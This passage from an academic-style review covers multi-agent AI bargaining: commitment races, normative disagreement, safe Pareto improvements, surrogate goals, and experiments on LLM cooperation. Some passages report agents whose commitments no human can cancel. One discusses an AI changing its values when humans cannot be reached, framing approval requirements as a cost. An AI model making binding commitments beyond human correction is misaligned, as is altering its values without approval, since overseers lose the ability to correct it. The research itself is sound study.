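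The theorem therefore shows that agents with these abilities have an efficient equilibrium available. It doesn't show that they will reach one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* illustrates the gap with two AI assistants that must agree on a time for their principals to meet:

| What the assistants choose | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
|---|---|---|
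| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant submits a program that can read the other's. A flexible program demands its principal's favourite slot unless the other program always demands its own favourite, in which case it accepts that slot. Suppose the first assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the second has submitted a flexible program and a 50% chance that it has submitted one that always demands slot 2. Always demanding slot 1 then gives the first principal 1.5 on average, while accepting slot 2 gives 1 for certain. If the second assistant reasons the same way, both submit programs that always demand their own principal's favourite slot, and the principals never meet. Both assistants could make commitments that depended on the other's code, but they had to choose their programs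 before seeing each other's.

### Racing to commit

The same thing can happen in Chicken without any programs. Suppose a driver can lock the steering wheel and thinks the other will keep going with probability q. Locking the wheel gives an average payoff of 1.5(1 − q), while swerving gives (1 − q) + 0.5q, or 1 − 0.5q, so locking is better if q is below 1/2. If both drivers put q at 0.4, each expects 0.9 from locking and 0.8 from swerving, so both lock their wheels and get 0.

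A driver who saw the other's locked wheel in time would swerve and get 0.5, so each driver has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this incentive could push advanced AI systems to commit too early. The argument concerns agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences, without regard to how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both "bullies" and "cowards", because they threaten anyone likely to give in but also yield to believable threats.

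In this argument, an agent can commit "first" even if it commits later in time, because another agent that works out its commitment will adapt to it. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns much about the others, although that is when it is most likely to make a mistake. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by Nash's solution and the other by a rival formula. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

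A milder clash of this kind occurred in Glass's tournament. One strategy refused to share with players who were generous to everyone, on the grounds that they subsidized cheats. Another refused to share with anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player. Each of the two shared with at least two other strategies, but they took everything from each other. They played two rounds together, each deciding once, and scored about 4.1 each. Sharing would have given them 6.9 each.

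One objection is that sensible agents would see such disasters coming. Kokotajlo replies that although the agents would be better off as a group if they thought longer, each could gain by committing sooner. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that software could bind itself far more completely than a person can, that its commitments would be more believable, and that concern for its reputation might restrain it less. These points show that a race to commit is possible. Kokotajlo considers the problem serious enough to study but is not certain that it is a big one.

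A commitment also has no effect on an agent that doesn't know about it. If both drivers wore blindfolds, neither could influence the other by locking the wheel, so they would have no reason to race to lock it first. They could still crash in the original game, however.

Delays in verification create a similar problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each create a successor bound to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. A waiting period during which both could still withdraw would help, though they might then compete over who had to withdraw.

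Hammond and colleagues also point out that nobody can correct a mistaken binding commitment. Their light-hearted example is a restaurant chain's offer of unlimited shrimp, which commentators have blamed for its bankruptcy. An AI agent's commitment may be believable only if no human can cancel it, so people who want their agents to be believed have a reason to hand over more control. In a network of agents, a few commitments could also trigger many others.

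### Ways to slow the race

One response to this problem is to make aggressive demands unprofitable. Clifton cites a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. Suppose two agents are dividing $10 and the first considers an even split fair. If the second demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing, the first accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then yields slightly less than $5 on average, so the second agent gains nothing by making it, however early it commits.

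This removes a greedy agent's incentive to demand $6, though slightly more than one deal in six will fail if the demand comes anyway. It works less well if the second agent sincerely believes that $6 is fair. That agent may have made the same kind of commitment in reverse, and then each will keep rejecting some of the other's offers to discourage what it sees as greed.

Clifton suggests that agents bargain again if their first commitments clash. They could add further layers, such as a third bargaining process in case their commitments about the second clash too. In Chicken, each driver could lock the wheel with a mechanism that releases it if the other driver has done the same, and then lets a shared coin decide who swerves. Two drivers with this mechanism would each get an average payoff of 1 instead of crashing.

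The second layer helps only if both drivers have compatible ones, and it can make them more willing to keep going. Suppose a driver thinks the other will commit to keep going with probability 0.6. Without a second layer, the driver expects 0.7 from swerving and 0.6 from keeping going, and so swerves. If the driver has a second layer and thinks a quarter of committed opponents have a matching one, the expected payoff from keeping going rises to 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, so the driver keeps going. If these beliefs are accurate, the driver crashes 45% of the time. Fallback agreements can partly reduce this risk by limiting how their existence affects the first demands.

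### When more believable threats do more damage

Slightly more believable commitments could lead to more threats and larger losses. Clifton supports this warning with unpublished modelling by the Center on Long-Term Risk, but a small example shows how it can happen.

Suppose one agent can demand $40 from another and threaten to damage its property if it refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost the first agent $10. The damage would cost half of all targets $100 and the other half $50, and the first agent can't tell which kind it is facing. If a target refuses, the first agent's commitment holds with probability c, and otherwise nothing happens. A target pays if its expected damage is more than $40, which means that c must be above 0.4 for the first kind and above 0.8 for the second:

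| Probability c that a refused threat is carried out | Does the first agent threaten? | Targets that pay | Average payment | Average value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | None | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | Yes | Half | $20 | $15 |
| 0.7 | Yes | Half | $20 | $21 |
| 1 | Yes | All | $40 | $0 |

When c is 0.2, nobody would pay, so the first agent has no reason to make a threat. When c is 0.5, threats become profitable because half the targets pay. The other half refuse, and in half of those cases the first agent carries out the threat, destroying $60 in total. When c rises to 0.7, no more targets pay, but a refusal is more likely to end in damage. Each carried-out threat is a bargaining failure, since both sides would have preferred no damage and no payment.

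Perfect credibility ends the destruction, but only because every target pays. The last row is therefore as efficient as the first, although the targets are $40 worse off. The example also depends on some targets refusing to pay when a threat is only moderately believable. If every target stood to lose $100, the losses would vanish as soon as c passed 0.4. So a partial increase in credibility is dangerous in some cases but not all, and the size of the danger depends on how much targets differ.

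### Commitments that need consent

These threats are unilateral, since an agent can make them without anyone else's agreement. Dafoe and colleagues contrast them with multilateral commitments, such as legal contracts, which take effect only if every party consents. They ask whether multilateral commitments might favour cooperation over coercion, but leave the question open.

One reason to think so is that a party that understands a contract normally won't sign it if it would be better off with no contract. Two traders would sign a contract to exchange parcels, but no target in the example above would sign one that let someone damage its property if it didn't pay $40. Contracts also avoid clashes between hasty commitments, because neither side is bound until both have accepted the same terms. A related experiment in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu and Subramanian, 2025)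 let learning agents propose joint plans and choose whether to commit to them. In several difficult mixed-motive tasks, these agents earned more than agents trained with other methods.

But requiring consent ensures only that a party does no worse than it would by refusing. If an agent has already made a believable threat, its target will sign a contract to pay $40 for safety. Similarly, a driver who has locked the steering wheel can offer a contract under which the other driver swerves. Contracts therefore favour cooperation most when the parties can sign them before either can bind itself alone.

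## Disagreement over which efficient outcome to choose

Ann and Ben want to go on holiday together, and each has an AI agent to arrange it. A week on the coast is worth 8 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and a week in the mountains is worth 5 to each. If the agents can't agree, neither friend goes, which is worth 0 to each. Both agents know all these numbers and keep their promises, and the friends don't pay each other.

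Suppose each agent aims for what is best for the pair. Ann's agent maximizes joint welfare, so it proposes the coast, because its total is 11, compared with 10 for the mountains. Ben's agent uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. It proposes the mountains, because their product is 25, compared with 24 for the coast. If both agents insist on their own standard, Ann and Ben stay at home, although both would prefer either holiday.

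Letting the agents draw lots doesn't settle the matter, because the standards then disagree about the odds:

| Standard | What it does | Chance of the coast | Ann's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximizes the sum of the gains | 100% | 8 | 3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gives both the same fraction of the most they could gain | 48% | 6.45 | 4.03 |
| Nash | Maximizes the product of the gains | 42% | 6.25 | 4.17 |
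| Egalitarian | Maximizes the smaller gain | 0% | 5 | 5 |

All four outcomes are Pareto-efficient, and all four standards are impartial, meaning that they would give the same result if the parties swapped places. Each standard also has a drawback. The utilitarian and egalitarian results depend on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling all of Ben's payoffs would not change his preferences, but the utilitarian result would switch to the mountains, and the egalitarian result would no longer be the mountains with certainty.

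The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can change when an unchosen option is removed. If the probability of getting a place on the coast were capped at two thirds, Ann's average under this standard would fall from 6.45 to 6.03, although the original lottery would still be possible. The Nash solution avoids both problems, but it can leave a party worse off when an option becomes more valuable to them. If the value of the coast to Ben rose to 4, the Nash solution would be the coast for certain, and Ben's average would fall from 4.17 to 4.

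### When separately trained agents meet

Stastny and colleagues introduced this problem to machine learning in 2021 and called it "normative disagreement". They had in mind companies that train their negotiating agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a standard. The problem largely disappears in symmetric games, where every possible outcome (a, b) has a counterpart (b, a). The holiday example isn't symmetric, but the game about meeting at the park or the museum is, and there every impartial standard recommends flipping a fair coin that both friends can see.

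Their experiments compared two social dilemmas with two asymmetric bargaining problems. One bargaining problem is a repeated game in which the players get (4, 1) if both choose one action, (2, 2) if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. In the other, two agents collect coins on a grid. They can pick up a "cooperation" coin only together, and it benefits one of them more. Each can also pick up "disagreement" coins of its own colour without the other. Always going for the cooperation coins maximizes their total payoff, while a standard that penalizes inequality lets the disadvantaged agent take some disagreement coins as compensation.

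The agents learned by one of two methods. The first is a form of tit-for-tat for complex environments. The agent learns one way of playing that is best by a chosen standard and another that punishes its partner, and it switches to punishment when it detects cheating. In the second method, called LOLA, the agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what its partner learns, but it has no explicit standard.

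In the social dilemmas, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the bargaining problems, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents that had trained together when both used the same standard, and much worse when they used different standards. The scoring was lenient, since a pair got full marks if its outcome was best by any of the standards in the experiment.

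LOLA agents failed even though they had no stated principles to disagree about. Pairs that trained together reached efficient outcomes, but different pairs reached different ones, so agents from different pairs clashed. In the coin game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes punished a partner for cheating when the partner was acting on its own idea of fair compensation.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one standard. Their version starts with one standard from a list it finds acceptable. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only what it judges to be real defection. In the repeated matrix game, pairs of these agents came close to the Pareto frontier and failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

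Flexibility has a price, however. An agent that accepts either of two standards will end up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only one. Suppose that two flexible agents would toss a coin between the coast and the mountains. Ann and Ben's payoffs then depend on their agents as follows:

| | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent insists on the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's agent is flexible** | 6.5, 4 | 5, 5 |
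| **Ann's agent insists on the coast** | 8, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. Ann does better with an insistent agent if the chance that Ben's agent insists is below 3/13, or about 23%, and Ben does better with one if the chance that Ann's agent insists is below 25%. In one equilibrium the agents insist with these probabilities, so both insist and ruin the holiday about 6% of the time. Choosing how flexible to make an agent is therefore a bargaining problem too. It is also hard to tell whether Ann and Ben hold their standards sincerely or for convenience, since the utilitarian standard favors Ann and the Nash solution favors Ben.

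Stastny and colleagues assumed that agents know each other's payoffs. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, dropped this assumption and studied a newcomer to a population of sensible agents that already cooperate well with one another. They proved that the newcomer can't be sure of cooperating with these agents if it doesn't know their conventions. It can learn by watching them, though.

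Copying a population's members for a whole interaction could require a number of observations that grows exponentially with the interaction's length. Loftin and colleagues found that an agent needs fewer observations if it copies them only until play is close to an efficient outcome and then commits to that outcome. A partner that learns from experience will either stay with that outcome or move to one that is better for itself. This method helps an agent join an existing convention, but if two populations with different conventions met, they would still have to settle which one to follow.

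### Making disagreement less costly

Even if agents can't agree on a standard, their principals may be able to agree on what happens if bargaining fails. Suppose there is also a dull campsite nearby, worth 5 to Ann and 3 to Ben. Before the agents start, Ann and Ben jointly instruct them to bargain as they otherwise would, but to book the campsite if they fail to agree, and to treat it as if it were worth 0 to both Ann and Ben.

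The agents now face the same game as before, so they have no reason to change their demands. If they would have clashed 6% of the time, as in the equilibrium above, Ann's average rises from 6.15 to 6.44 and Ben's from 3.75 to 3.92. If they would have clashed more often, both gain more. Ann and Ben don't need to know how often their agents would clash or agree on what is fair.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for principals who trust their representatives' strategic skill. The principals can jointly restrict their representatives to some of the available actions and tell them to value the outcomes differently. The method assumes that representatives play games with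 the same structure in the same way. Each outcome of the original game then has a counterpart in the new one, and the principals look for a new game in which every outcome is at least as good for both of them as its counterpart in the original.

Ann and Ben might not agree to toss a coin between the coast and the mountains, though that may seem simpler than the instruction about the campsite. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain why in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If Ann expects Ben's agent to give way, she expects 8 without the coin and only 6.5 with it. Ben may be just as confident that Ann's agent will give way, in which case he expects 5 without the coin and 4 with it. Even if they are less confident, each has a reason to pretend to be this confident. They don't need to resolve this disagreement to accept the instruction about the campsite,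 because neither loses by it whichever of them is right.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study a version that leaves the representatives' values unchanged. The players choose between symbols, and binding commitments turn each combination of symbols into a real outcome. In one example, two drivers play a form of Chicken in which they get −9 each if they crash and 3 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver can also concede completely, which would give the other 8, but no sensible driver would choose to do this.

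If the drivers can commit to use that option and share the proceeds, they can turn every payoff x into 0.5x + 2.5. A crash now gives each of them -2 instead of -9, and a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1. A driver who keeps going while the other swerves still gets 5. Multiplying payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which choices are best, so the drivers have no reason to play differently.

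To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method could improve about 6% of the games, symbols alone about 9%, and symbols combined with payments about 46%. But in roughly 70% of the games made improvable by payments, only one player could gain. Random games are also a poor guide to how often real negotiations would allow an improvement.

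In their most unusual proposal, the drivers agree never to crash in reality, but if their symbols indicate a crash, each pays as much as it would have cost. Beforehand, they sell an outsider the right to collect these payments and share the price. Only the buyer has to estimate how likely a crash is. The arrangement is like insurance in reverse, and it can help in almost any game whose total payoff isn't fixed.

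A game may have several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may disagree over which to adopt. For example, Ann would like a fallback closer to the coast. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, it arose in only about 3% of the cases where the original method worked, but in about 18% of the cases where symbols and payments worked, because payments give the players more to divide. The true difficulty may be greater, since the calculation assumed that the players knew what each improvement was worth to the other.

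The assumption that representatives play equivalent games in the same way is also less safe for language models than for ideal players. Perrault and Wilder found that small changes in wording can alter a model's choices.

### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann proposed a related idea, surrogate goals, in 2017. A principal gives its agent an additional goal meant to attract threats that would otherwise target something the principal cares about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. If Bob's agent cares as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead. Her chance of success and her costs are the same, but Bob loses nothing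 if she carries out the threat.

In the earlier example of threats for $40, the average loss was $15 when the threatening agent carried out half of the refused threats, and $12.50 of that was damage to the targets. If the target's agent had a surrogate goal, so that it cared as much about the other side burning $10 as about the damage to its principal, only the remaining $2.50 would be lost. Targets would still pay $40 as often as before, so the surrogate goal makes failed threats less harmful without making threats less profitable.

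This is an advantage over refusing all threats, because it gives the other side no reason to object. But a threatener with no preference between the two targets might still choose the harmful one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but he risks being harmed if Alice hasn't noticed the surrogate goal. She also has to believe that his agent has that goal.

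Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared how often models gave in to each. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning a model on suitable examples worked much better, and so did a method with three separate prompts. The first detects a threat to burn money, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third asks for a response to the rewritten version without revealing that the original threat was harmless.

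The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. An agent with this surrogate goal shouldn't care about burning money when nobody is making a threat, and in 1,216 such scenarios the method changed the models' choices by only about 1–5%. The models were old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. The experiments had no real threatener who might doubt the surrogate goal, and some models needed special instructions to keep them from refusing every threat.

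### A fallback that agents could adopt separately

The campsite instruction assumed that Ann and Ben act together. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask whether agents deciding separately would have reason to adopt a fallback. As in the previous section's scheduling example, each agent submits the program it expects to be best for its principal, though its expectations may be wrong.

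Each program in the paper has a default way of bargaining and a renegotiation step. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead. If the sets overlap, the programs carry out an outcome that is Pareto-efficient among those in the overlap. Otherwise, they use their defaults.

The main theorem gives conditions under which each party can expect at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. This is 5 for Ann, from the mountains, and 3 for Ben, from the coast. After a clash, Ann's program adds to its set every outcome that gives Ben exactly 3 and Ann at least 5. Ben's program adds every outcome that gives Ann exactly 5 and Ben at least 3. The only outcome both programs add gives Ann 5 and Ben 3, so they book the campsite. In the scheduling example, the same rule selects slot 3.

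Offering the campsite seems to carry little risk for Ann, because Ben gains nothing by holding out for it when he could get 3 by accepting the coast. Suppose that Ann's program instead guaranteed a coin toss after every clash. Ben would then average 4 by holding out and 3 by giving way, so an agent that would have accepted the coast would now have a reason to refuse it. If it refused, Ann's average payoff would drop from 8 to 6.5. If Ben's program made the same guarantee, Ann's agent would average 6.5 by holding out instead of getting 5 by accepting the mountains. Any guaranteed fallback worth more than 5 to Ann or more than 3 to Ben gives at least one of their agents a reason to hold out.

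The paper's bound is consistent with this reasoning. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that a program with the additions is expected to do at least as well for its principal as the same program without them. They also show that their conditions can't guarantee appreciably more, even if the programs renegotiate many times and improve on the previous outcome each time. If each of two agents expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both may concede very little and finish barely above (5, 3).

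But the theorem depends on what agents believe about each other. Ann's agent must be certain that Ben's program won't respond to her offer by withdrawing outcomes that she would have liked better. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé defend this assumption by arguing that Ben would gain nothing from such a response. In the holiday example, however, he would lose nothing either, because he gets 3 whether he accepts the coast or holds out for the campsite. The theorem therefore relies heavily on an assumption about how agents break ties.

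The guarantee also protects only against the worst conflicts. In Fearon's example, each side expects $30 from fighting over $100. Giving the other side everything is efficient, so a side's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome is $0. That is less than it expects from fighting, so the guarantee adds nothing. If fighting cost each side $80 instead of $20, both would expect to lose $30, and the guarantee would prevent that loss.

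### Whether a fallback raises demands

A fallback is safe only if the agents demand no more than they would have without it. Suppose that Ann and Ben's agents know about the campsite when they decide whether to insist, and value it as their principals do. If Ben's agent is flexible, Ann gets 8 if her agent insists and 6.5 if it is flexible. If Ben's agent insists, she gets 5 either way. Insisting is therefore never worse for Ann, and the same is true for Ben. If both agents insist, Ann and Ben always end up at the campsite with 5 and 3. Without the fallback, they averaged 6.15 and 3.75 in the equilibrium where the agents clashed 6% of the time.

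Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach avoids this by having the agents treat the fallback as if it were as bad as a clash. Agents that choose their own programs need another way to reassure each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two possible conditions in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. One is that an agent should make the same demands as it would have if its counterpart had refused to take part. The other is that it should make the same demands as it would have if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse.

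An agent can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, it might demand 60% of a resource because it expects its counterpart to take part, and keep that demand even if the counterpart refuses. If it had known the counterpart would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. Once the demand is set, the counterpart does no worse by taking part than by refusing, but the prospect of a fallback has already raised the demand. If the counterpart then refuses, conflict is more likely than if nobody had thought of a fallback. The Center considers it an open question which condition agents would require.

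An agent could protect itself by offering a fallback only to counterparts that don't raise their demands in response. The Center acknowledges that the published renegotiation algorithm needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, so counterparts can exploit it by bargaining harder.

Even a corrected version would require an agent to verify what its counterpart would have demanded in circumstances that never arose. The theorem makes this possible by assuming that the programs can read each other's code precisely, that everyone knows the payoffs, and that the agents commit independently. Real agents may know only whether a counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements. Some agents might demand more from every counterpart that does, so offering a fallback could hurt the agent that offers it.

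Surrogate goals may require less knowledge. If a principal gives its agent a surrogate goal and then lets the agent do all the bargaining, others might only have to verify that the goal has changed. The agent has no reason to take more risks, because it now cares about the substitute as much as about the original. But if the principal set its demands before adding the surrogate goal, it would choose them knowing that failed threats would no longer hurt it.

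The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then made it impossible to reach any human, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal that would have limited the damage. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such options, and reports that the models it has tried mostly reason poorly about the subject.

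## Experiments with language-model agents in social dilemmas

Language models may reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, but researchers have tested them far more often on social dilemmas. The main obstacle in these dilemmas is the temptation to defect, rather than disagreement about what is fair. One approach is to build agents that resist this temptation, and another is to change the rules so that agents no longer gain by defecting.

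### Changing the rules instead of the agents

Tewolde and colleagues built the CoopEval benchmark to compare different rules with the same agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They told every agent to maximize its own points. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the others from 2025. By December 2026, even the newest were about a year old, and their developers had released stronger models.

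The agents played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally. Each player gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a lone free-rider gets 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides, at the same time, whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if they do neither. If the first invests but the second keeps the returns, the investor gets nothing and the other player gets 20.

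The fourth game, the Traveler's Dilemma, requires more steps of reasoning. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each player gets that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. If both name $5, each gets $5, but either could get $6 by naming $4 instead. The other would then do better to name $3, and the undercutting continues until both name $2.

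When the agents played each game once with no additional rules, nearly all of them defected. Only GPT-4o often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four kinds of rule:

- **Repetition:** the same players continue with probability 0.8 after each round, and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners every round but can see each partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
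- **Mediators:** players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan is public and can depend on who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, voted on the proposals, and then decided whether to use the winning one.

The two traders from earlier sections could use either device. A mediator could send both parcels if both traders delegate to it, and otherwise send nothing. A trader whose partner delegates then gets 1 by delegating too and at most 0 by refusing. A contract could instead require a trader who receives a parcel without sending one to pay the other trader 1. A trader who cheats a cooperator would then get 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the cheated trader would get 0.5 instead of −0.5, so each trader would do better by sending a parcel,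 whatever the other did.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that such rules can work in any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it. Under their Theorem 1, players with access to mediators or contracts can obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every player's strategy remains a best response after any history of play, so nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out. Players can also achieve this through repetition, or through reputation with the fuller records, if another round is likely enough. In the proof, everyone plays the better outcome until somebody deviates, after which they all return to the original equilibrium.

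The section on commitments gave a threshold for repetition, (T − R)/(T − P). It is 1/4 in the Traveler's Dilemma, 1/2 in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the public goods game, and 5/8 for the tempted player in the trust game. The experiment's continuation probability of 0.8 is above all of these thresholds.

Like the commitment folk theorem, Theorem 1 leaves bad equilibria in place, including one in which everybody defects and rejects any contract, so it could not predict whether the models would cooperate. In the results, a score of 0 means that everyone got what universal defection pays, and a score of 1 means that everyone got what universal cooperation pays:

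| Rules | Average score | Score after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The margins of error are 0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediators, so their ranking could plausibly be reversed. The gap between reputation and contracts is too large to be explained by margin of error.

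Reputation worked poorly, although in theory it should have been sufficient. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, most models defected in at least half of their first rounds, before anyone had a record. Models were also less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Giving them more information about past partners made the results worse. Yet reputation can affect similar models in other settings. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models, which included GPT-5.2, had average cooperation scores of 61.9 with partners of good reputation and 41.5 with partners of bad reputation.

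Contracts worked well partly because a group needed only one good draft. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. Agents usually accepted the contract that won the vote. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B delegated to mediators less reliably, which largely explains why mediators scored lower than contracts.

### What selection did to the agents

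Tewolde and colleagues calculated the last column of the table from the payoffs already recorded, to estimate what would happen if users kept switching to models that scored better. The six models began with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps those with above-average scores gained share. The calculation left out reputation because partners change constantly in those games, so each combination of models has no fixed payoff.

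With no additional rules, selection removed the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. When games were repeated or agents could use mediators or contracts, selection mostly removed agents that used these rules poorly, and cooperation became almost universal. GPT-4o declined in both cases. Without the added rules, it cooperated even though this lowered its score. With them, it often missed the gains from cooperating.

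This is strong evidence that rules can matter more than an agent's disposition. Under different rules, the same agents, still instructed to be selfish, went from near-universal defection to collecting most of the gains from cooperation. They explained their choices mainly by citing their own payoffs and equilibrium reasoning. Good rules can make cooperation the winning strategy, whereas a developer who relies on an agent's generosity may lose users to a more selfish rival.

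How well rules work still depends on the agents' abilities. Before selection, agents with contracts missed a fifth of the possible gains and divided the rest unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under universal cooperation, so part of its score came at other models' expense. Claude averaged only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

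The experimenters' software also enforced the rules perfectly, making every payment and carrying out every mediator's plan. Repetition doesn't need such enforcement, so its score of 0.99 after selection is especially encouraging. But the selection calculation only changed the shares of six existing models, so it could not introduce a new agent built to exploit the others.

### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

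Two studies from 2025 had suggested that better reasoning makes models more selfish. Their main subjects were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested four pairs of models in six games, with 100 trials of each. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute money to a project that doubles it and divides it equally. A dollar contributed therefore returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it. The models contributed in the following share of trials:

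| Without explicit reasoning | Contributed | With explicit reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than how much they reason, so Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to break its decision into steps. Its contribution rate fell from 96% with a single step to 33% with 15. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure its self-interest. The prompt may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as how carefully the model pursued it.

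The losses grew when groups of four played for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, so a user choosing between the two models would have had a reason to pick o1, even though groups with more copies of it earned less overall.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents enforce cooperation themselves. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each received 20 tokens per round. The experimenters multiplied contributions to a common project by 1.6 and divided the result equally. Agents could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. If everyone in that group contributed everything, each would get 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

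The four models without explicit reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which the study defined as giving 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time. The difference was smaller for o3-mini, another reasoning model. As its reasoning setting rose from low to medium to high, its average contribution increased from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, while its free-riding rate went from 7% to 0% to 30%. The high setting had only one run, so these results can't establish a trend.

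CoopEval weakens the evidence for a link between reasoning and selfishness, because Gemini 3 Flash defected in single games whether or not it reasoned first. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced. The instructions could also explain the result, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximize their own points. An agent that competently follows that instruction will defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

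A larger comparison also suggests that differences in cooperation come from training rather than reasoning itself. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it. Between generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

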